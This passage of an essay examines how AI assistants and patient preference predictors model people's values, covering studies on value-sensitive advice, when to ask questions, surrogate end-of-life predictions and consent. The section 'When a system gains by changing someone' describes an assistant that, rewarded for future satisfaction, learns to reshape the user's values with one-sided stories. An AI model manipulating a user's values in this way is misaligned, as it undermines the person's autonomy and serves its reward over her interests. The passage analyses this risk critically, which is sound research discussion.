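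Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning behind it. When Rakshit and colleagues had a second program compare GPT-4o's direct advice with its stated values and rewrite the advice, agreement between the two rose from 0.45 to 0.58 after two rounds. Repairing only the reasoning raised it from 0.43 to 0.44. The rewriting program used the same judge that produced the final scores, which probably inflated the gain. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten advice in 65% of cases, excluding ties. Ana's assistant should therefore check the letter against her profile, even when the reasoning behind it looks sensible.

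In medicine, the values come from the patient. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, and added a sentence about what the patient wanted. In one version, the patient cared more about quality of life than living longer. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Those values changed the models' ratings of their advice by about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When the values implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in only 62.5% of cases. The choice of model could matter more than the patient's values, because when the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 3.5 on average and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 2.0. That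 difference is larger than the average effect of the patient's values on any of the models.

Some chest pain needs the same treatment whatever the patient prefers, so a small change in the advice isn't necessarily a failure. Basu had no doctors' answers to show how much the advice should have changed, and the models rated their own recommendations. Basu also used only two cases and asked each question once. The study is still good evidence that patients can learn very little from a sentence such as "given your wish to avoid side effects" about whether the advice would have been different without that wish.

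GPT-5.2 did not become more responsive when asked to list the patient's values first. Asking it to score every treatment against those values raised the average change from 0.17 to 0.23, but none of the prompting strategies Basu tried produced a statistically reliable improvement. If the result holds up, it supports using methods that score options explicitly.

Models respond to evidence about a user's spending. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two hotel rooms for a user 240 times and worked out how much extra the models would pay for features such as a harbour view. With no information about the user, the models would generally pay more than real guests in an earlier study. Examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room raised the amounts, and examples of cheap choices lowered them.

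Using past choices to guide action is the right direction, but those choices need interpreting. If Ana's last three hotel rooms were expensive because her employer paid for them, an assistant that continues the pattern will overspend when she books a room near her father's hospital. Reusens and colleagues also had to drop several smaller models because some kept choosing whichever room came first and some seemed to prefer higher prices.

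### When should the assistant ask?

All of these systems produce an answer, however uncertain it is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt even requires a decisive recommendation. Ana's assistant could ask her instead.

Researchers study this choice with assistance games, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but the machine must infer what earns it from what the person does and says. Asking a question is one of the machine's possible actions, and it is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the interruption.

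Suppose the assistant has Ana's weights right but is uncertain what she means by care. It assigns a 70% probability to being with her father and 30% to paying for the best nurse. The totals for each meaning are the same as in the earlier example.

| Reply | Being with him (70%) | Paying for a nurse (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.525 |
| Decline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.510 |
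| Defer | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.580 |

Without asking, the assistant should defer, for an expected 0.580. If it asks and Ana answers correctly, it can defer in the first case and accept in the second:

$$0.7\times0.61+0.3\times0.77=0.658$$

The question is therefore worth 0.078. Since Ana gives achievement a weight of 0.3, that equals a gain of 0.26 in her reply's achievement score, which is surely worth a minute of her time. If the assistant were 95% sure that she wants to be with her father, the question would be worth only 0.013.

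Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two times for a phone call. One is worth 0.61 to Ana and the other 0.60, but the assistant has no idea which is which. It is less certain here than it was about care, yet asking would gain her only 0.005 on average. If it asked about every such detail, the interruptions would soon outweigh the benefit of the answers.

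A question is also worth less when Ana's answer is less reliable. If she gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, whichever meaning was true, the question about care would be worth 0.036 instead of 0.078. This is another reason to ask her about something concrete that she can judge easily, rather than about her values in general.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of asking. It covers only the three listed replies, but Ana might say she would like to work from home. It also treats each reply as final. In practice, she can still accept or decline after a deferral, but she can't easily withdraw an acceptance. The assistant should therefore be more willing to ask before accepting than the totals alone would justify.

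The decision to ask depends on the 30% chance the assistant gives to the other meaning of care. If its makers had built in the assumption that care means being there, the assistant would give the other meaning no chance. It would then calculate that asking about care was worth nothing and send the deferral, even though Ana wanted the job so that she could pay for the nurse.

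## Should a system act on its model when the person changes or cannot be asked?

An assistant that is unsure what Ana means by "care" can ask her. But suppose her father has a stroke and can no longer speak or follow a conversation. He will probably die without a ventilator, but might live for years on one without recognising his family. He left no written instructions, so the doctors ask Ana what he would have wanted.

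When a patient can no longer make a decision, the medical ethics standard of substituted judgment says that the person deciding for him, the surrogate, should choose as he would have. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites evidence that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even when they are close relatives. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

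### Predicting a patient's choice

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called the Patient Preference Predictor to help with such decisions. It would use large surveys in which people say how they would want doctors to treat them in hypothetical situations. The program would learn how the answers vary with details such as age and apply that pattern to the patient. If 70% of men like Ana's father would refuse the ventilator, it would estimate a 70% chance that he would refuse.

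Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind ignores the patient's own reasons. Group data can also mislead. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates*, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records might infer from this pattern that a Black patient wants resuscitation, even though the pattern partly reflects other patients' distrust of their doctors.

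In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model on material specific to the patient, such as his earlier treatment decisions, and then ask it what he would choose. They argue that its predictions would reflect his own values and reasons more directly, and might also be more accurate.

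These proposals have had little practical effect. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no clinic had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after the first was proposed.

### How accurate are the predictors?

Starke and Jox argued that a language model could not apply a patient's personal reasoning. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that they later helped develop an early prototype that used a different kind of machine learning and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is about as accurate as relatives usually are, though the figures for relatives come from other studies, which asked different questions.

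In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 sample choices to learn from, and it did about as well, at 70.5%. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, had used 50 synthetic patients based on real choices about cancer care, each answering 48 questions. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, notes that accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. It says it is unclear whether language models can predict how one patient differs from another, which is what Ana would need.

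Putting examples in a prompt doesn't always help. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients improved their predictions of that person's further choices little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82.4% of the time, so the examples contained useful information. As in the earlier kidney studies, some of that accuracy may come from choices that most people would make.

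In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore trained an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. They listed their goals, such as avoiding suffering, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%). The National University of Singapore quotes this figure on its page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a predictor under development.

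In nine cases, however, the participant had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation and then switched to it. The agent and the participant had made the same choice in only 56 of the 75 cases, or 75%. Picking the most common answer in each scenario would have matched the participant's choice in 53 of the 75. The agent may have learned something about the individuals, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

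Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of Park and colleagues' interview study. They write that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that 85% is relative to people's own consistency, while the surrogates' 68% is a raw score. The interview simulations' raw score was at most about 69%, on survey questions rather than medical choices.

No test can check the prediction for Ana's father. He can't confirm it now, and he never will if the doctors withhold treatment and he dies. If he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors on people who can still decide, by comparing the predictions with their answers to hypothetical scenarios. This is probably the best available method, but healthy people may misjudge what they would want when ill.

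### Is a predictor unhelpful or unnecessary?

Suppose Ana's father once wrote to a friend that he could imagine nothing worse than lying helpless on a machine. Ana could read the message itself and see when he wrote it, to whom, and whether he was joking. Fine-tuning a model on the message loses those details, because it turns the message into small changes spread across the model's parameters.

If the person never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in their style, but it will rest on patterns in what other people wrote. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, concludes that the personal predictor fails with or without good evidence. If there is good evidence, people would do better to look at it directly, and if there isn't, the model only makes a group prediction look personal.

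Evidence of a person's values can also conflict. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently told a close friend that she doubts this, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably ask for life support, because most of them express the old view. What she told her friend may be better evidence of what she now believes.

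Marchegiani proposes a program that retrieves evidence instead. It would turn the doctors' question into two opposite statements, one for the treatment and one against, and use embeddings to find the passages in the patient's records closest in meaning to each. Ana would then see her father's words on both sides, with dates and sources, and weigh them with the doctors.

This design also has drawbacks. The search could miss an important passage, show Ana private messages that her father never wanted her to see, or leave her as undecided as before. Marchegiani regards the last outcome as honest when the evidence is mixed.

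The argument is strongest against a fine-tuned model that gives only a verdict, and weaker when the evidence consists of many small signs. Perhaps no message from Ana's father mentions a ventilator, but hundreds show how much he hated depending on others. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews improved accuracy by about 5 points even on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied in the interviews. So personal information can help a model without containing the answer, though that study put the interview in the prompt and did not fine-tune the model.

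A retriever could show Ana some of those messages, but she would still have to draw the inference herself. Marchegiani accepts that experiments have yet to show whether a predictor would be more accurate, and asks that it be compared with the retriever as well as with relatives. The predictor would probably have to be clearly more accurate to make up for being harder to check.

Earp and colleagues suggest that a model could give reasons for its predictions. In their example, it cites an email from 1990 in which John said he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Ana could check that the email exists, but this wouldn't show what led to the prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. She would then be relying on the email itself, much as she would if a retriever had found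 it.

### Would a correct prediction respect him?

Marchegiani reports Annoni's argument that predicting a patient's preferences accurately isn't enough to respect his autonomy, because autonomy includes taking part in the decision and a prediction leaves him out. Annoni holds that a surrogate respects a patient's autonomy only by following preferences he expressed through an act of self-determination, such as an advance directive, a document stating which treatments he would accept. A remark in an email doesn't qualify, because it reveals the patient's attitude but writing it wasn't a decision.

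Earp and colleagues reply that a personal predictor draws on what the patient himself has expressed and so preserves some of his identity and agency. Annoni seems right that the result would not be the father's decision. But the father can no longer decide, and his earlier remarks are still better evidence of what he wanted than Ana's own wishes are. The objection counts more against presenting a prediction as his decision than against using it as evidence.

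Designers must also decide whether the system should predict what a patient would choose or what fits his deeper values. Suppose an unconscious patient wanted to live but had always refused drips because he was terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that the predictor should recommend treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have made him refuse it. Because this patient is unconscious, his fear need not stop the doctors from giving him medicine through a drip.

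This aim makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. A test that scores predictions against people's actual choices would count recommending a drip as an error, even though the designers intend it. Someone also has to judge whether his refusals came from fear or from a value, and as with the form that Ana kept putting off, behaviour alone can't show which.

Advance directives would avoid much of this difficulty, and Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, considers strong incentives for people to write them. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences treatment decisions at the end of life. They credit Ballantyne and Style with a sensible combination, in which a predictor drafts a directive while the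 person is well enough to correct it. Ana's father could then have approved the instructions himself, which should answer much of Annoni's objection.

### Which self should the system follow?

People's wishes can change even while they are making such plans. In Sim and colleagues' study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference over the five rounds. Their goals for care and their trade-offs of pain and cost changed more than their lifestyle preferences. One participant lowered both trade-off ratings from 5 to 1 after reading a scenario about long dependence and a nursing home.

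Some participants, though, changed their settings to steer the agent, not because they had changed their minds. People's answers also vary between sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues found. A revised answer therefore doesn't prove that the person's values have changed.

When a person's values change, acting on their past, present or predicted values can lead to different actions. Suppose that before her father's illness Ana had the weights her brother has now. Today she has the weights from the earlier example, and the assistant predicts that another year of looking after her father will make care matter still more to her. The scores for each reply stay the same.

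| Whose weights | Achievement, care, security | Accept | Decline | Defer | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana before the illness | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.58 | Accept |
| Ana now | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Defer |
| Ana in a year, as predicted | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.63 | Decline |

Even perfect predictions of all three sets of weights would not determine which one the assistant should use. While Ana can answer for herself, her present values have the best claim to guide it, since she can reject an old profile or a forecast of how she will change. The assistant could still use the forecast to inform her, for example by telling her that people in her position often come to regret leaving, and let her decide how much that matters.

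The forecast also depends on what she does. If she goes abroad, she may come to care more about achievement and be glad she went, but if she stays, she may be equally glad she stayed. In that case, the assistant couldn't use her later approval to choose between the two.

The conflict is harder when the person can no longer reflect on it. Suppose Ana's father had developed dementia instead of having a stroke. Years ago he wrote that he would want no antibiotics once he stopped recognising his children. He no longer recognises them and has pneumonia, but he enjoys music and his lunch and shows no wish to die. Under substituted judgment, his carers would follow his earlier wishes. Earp and colleagues say that carers should still ask about a patient's current attitudes, which may be clues to earlier ones or deserve consideration in their own right. Neither this advice nor a better predictor of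 his earlier wishes settles what to do when his earlier and current attitudes conflict.

### When a system gains by changing someone

Suppose a developer rewards Ana's assistant for how satisfied she is with her situation in six months. The assistant could ask for the deferral and otherwise leave her alone. If her values stayed the same, her satisfaction would be 0.61. Or it could keep sending her stories about people who flourished abroad until her weights matched her brother's. She would then accept the job, and her satisfaction would be 0.66.

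The second plan earns more reward, although its outcome is worth only 0.42 by Ana's current values. This can happen even if the developer intended no manipulation. A reinforcement learner could learn by trial and error that such stories raise her later ratings, without representing them as a way to change her values.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training methods assume fixed preferences and can therefore reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

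A simple remedy is to judge every outcome by Ana's present values. The assistant then gains nothing by turning her into someone easier to satisfy, but it also has a reason to prevent changes that she would welcome. If a course or a new friendship might lead her to value her career more, the assistant could count her later choices as losses and steer her away from that course or friendship.

A shorter planning horizon can partly help, because an assistant that considers only the next reply gains nothing from a change that takes months. But it would be bad at anything that requires planning, such as judging what Ana could do with eight extra weeks.

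### Preferences about preferences

Ana may have views about which of her desires should count. She might enjoy her colleagues' admiration but wish it mattered less to her. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, proposes using such views to combine a person's conflicting values into one reward.

Each value has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. A value can also endorse or oppose other values. Ignoring complications, the adjusted weight of value $v$ is

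$$w'(v)=\max\Big(0,\;w(v)+\sum_u w(u)\,e_u(v)\Big)$$

Here $w(v)$ is the original weight, and $e_u(v)$ is how strongly another value $u$ endorses $v$, with negative numbers for disapproval. Suppose admiration has a weight of 0.6 for Ana. She also believes, with a weight of 0.5, that she shouldn't care what her colleagues think, and the endorsement of admiration under this belief is −0.8. The adjusted weight of admiration is then 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

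Values can refer to each other in circles, so the essay's full method adjusts them one after another, in every possible order, and averages the results. With these two values, Ana's disapproval takes effect in only one of the two orders. The average is (0.2 + 0.6)/2, or 0.4, so the method counts only half of her disapproval. Armstrong accepts some such arbitrary choices. He wants a method that covers all of a person's values and avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current standards, even if it isn't elegant.

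The method also predicts what a person would come to think about questions they haven't considered yet. But their answer can depend on how the question is presented, so an AI that chose the description could also determine the resulting value. In the essay's example, a person would oppose liposuction after a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by" and favour it after one that begins "efficient people can optimise by".

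Armstrong's solution is to count only possible futures in which a person's values develop without undue influence from the AI. This is the right condition, but it assumes that we can tell undue influence from ordinary help. Any description of the job abroad will stress some facts over others, and saying nothing would leave Ana with the company's description. Armstrong says that a definition of these futures is vitally important and still needs to be established.

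Averaging over possible futures can also produce a weight that fits none of them. If Ana is equally likely to end up caring completely about her career or not at all, the method gives her career a weight of one half. If she also wants to agree with the reward the AI works out for her, the AI could serve that wish by pushing her towards one half. Some people so dislike being told what they value that they would reject any answer the AI gave, and Armstrong doesn't know how to solve this problem.

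*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes that a system follow norms that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected could negotiate and agree on. A lawyer works somewhat like this, following the client's instructions and giving frank advice but not trying to make the client easier to please.

A norm against covertly changing Ana's values would rule out the campaign of stories, however high its expected reward. People would still have to agree on what counts as covert influence. The norm also does not determine whether Ana should accept the job, so the assistant would still need a model of her values to choose among the permitted replies.

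### Consent and persuasion

Ana's father can no longer agree to let a program read his emails. Earp and colleagues would prefer people to decide in advance which records a predictor may use, and they would respect a refusal to include social media. If nobody asked him in time, a surrogate might consent for him, or the program could use only what he had published, which would probably make it less accurate. Running the model on local computers would avoid sending his data to another company. None of these steps gets consent from the people who wrote to him, and his messages may reveal their private lives too. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the retrieved passages first.

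Permission for one use shouldn't count as permission for every other. Ana might let her assistant record that she would give up money to be near her father, so that it can write letters for her. The company's recruiter could use the same information to persuade her. Offering to relocate her father as well might help her, but holding the offer until the evening after bad news from the hospital would use her care for him to undermine her judgment.

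A medical predictor could also influence the family it is supposed to inform. Marchegiani imagines one that writes "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying" in the patient's style. Ana might find that very hard to refuse, even if the model had no relevant evidence. A neutral report would be less misleading, especially if it included whether the prediction was based on her father's words or on what similar people want.

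It isn't clear how much people defer to such systems. Critics worry that relatives will feel obliged to follow a predictor. The participants in Singapore, who were deciding for themselves, changed their position in nine of the 19 cases where the agent disagreed with them. They may have heard a good reason they had overlooked or given in to a confident explanation. Asking them again weeks later, without the agent, would show whether the change lasted.

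Asking for approval only afterwards is a poor safeguard against manipulation. If the stories about careers abroad changed Ana, she would probably say she was grateful for them. Her assistant should ask before it tries to influence her, and record what she permits. She might welcome encouragement to worry less about what her colleagues think of her, but forbid any attempt to change how much she cares about her father.
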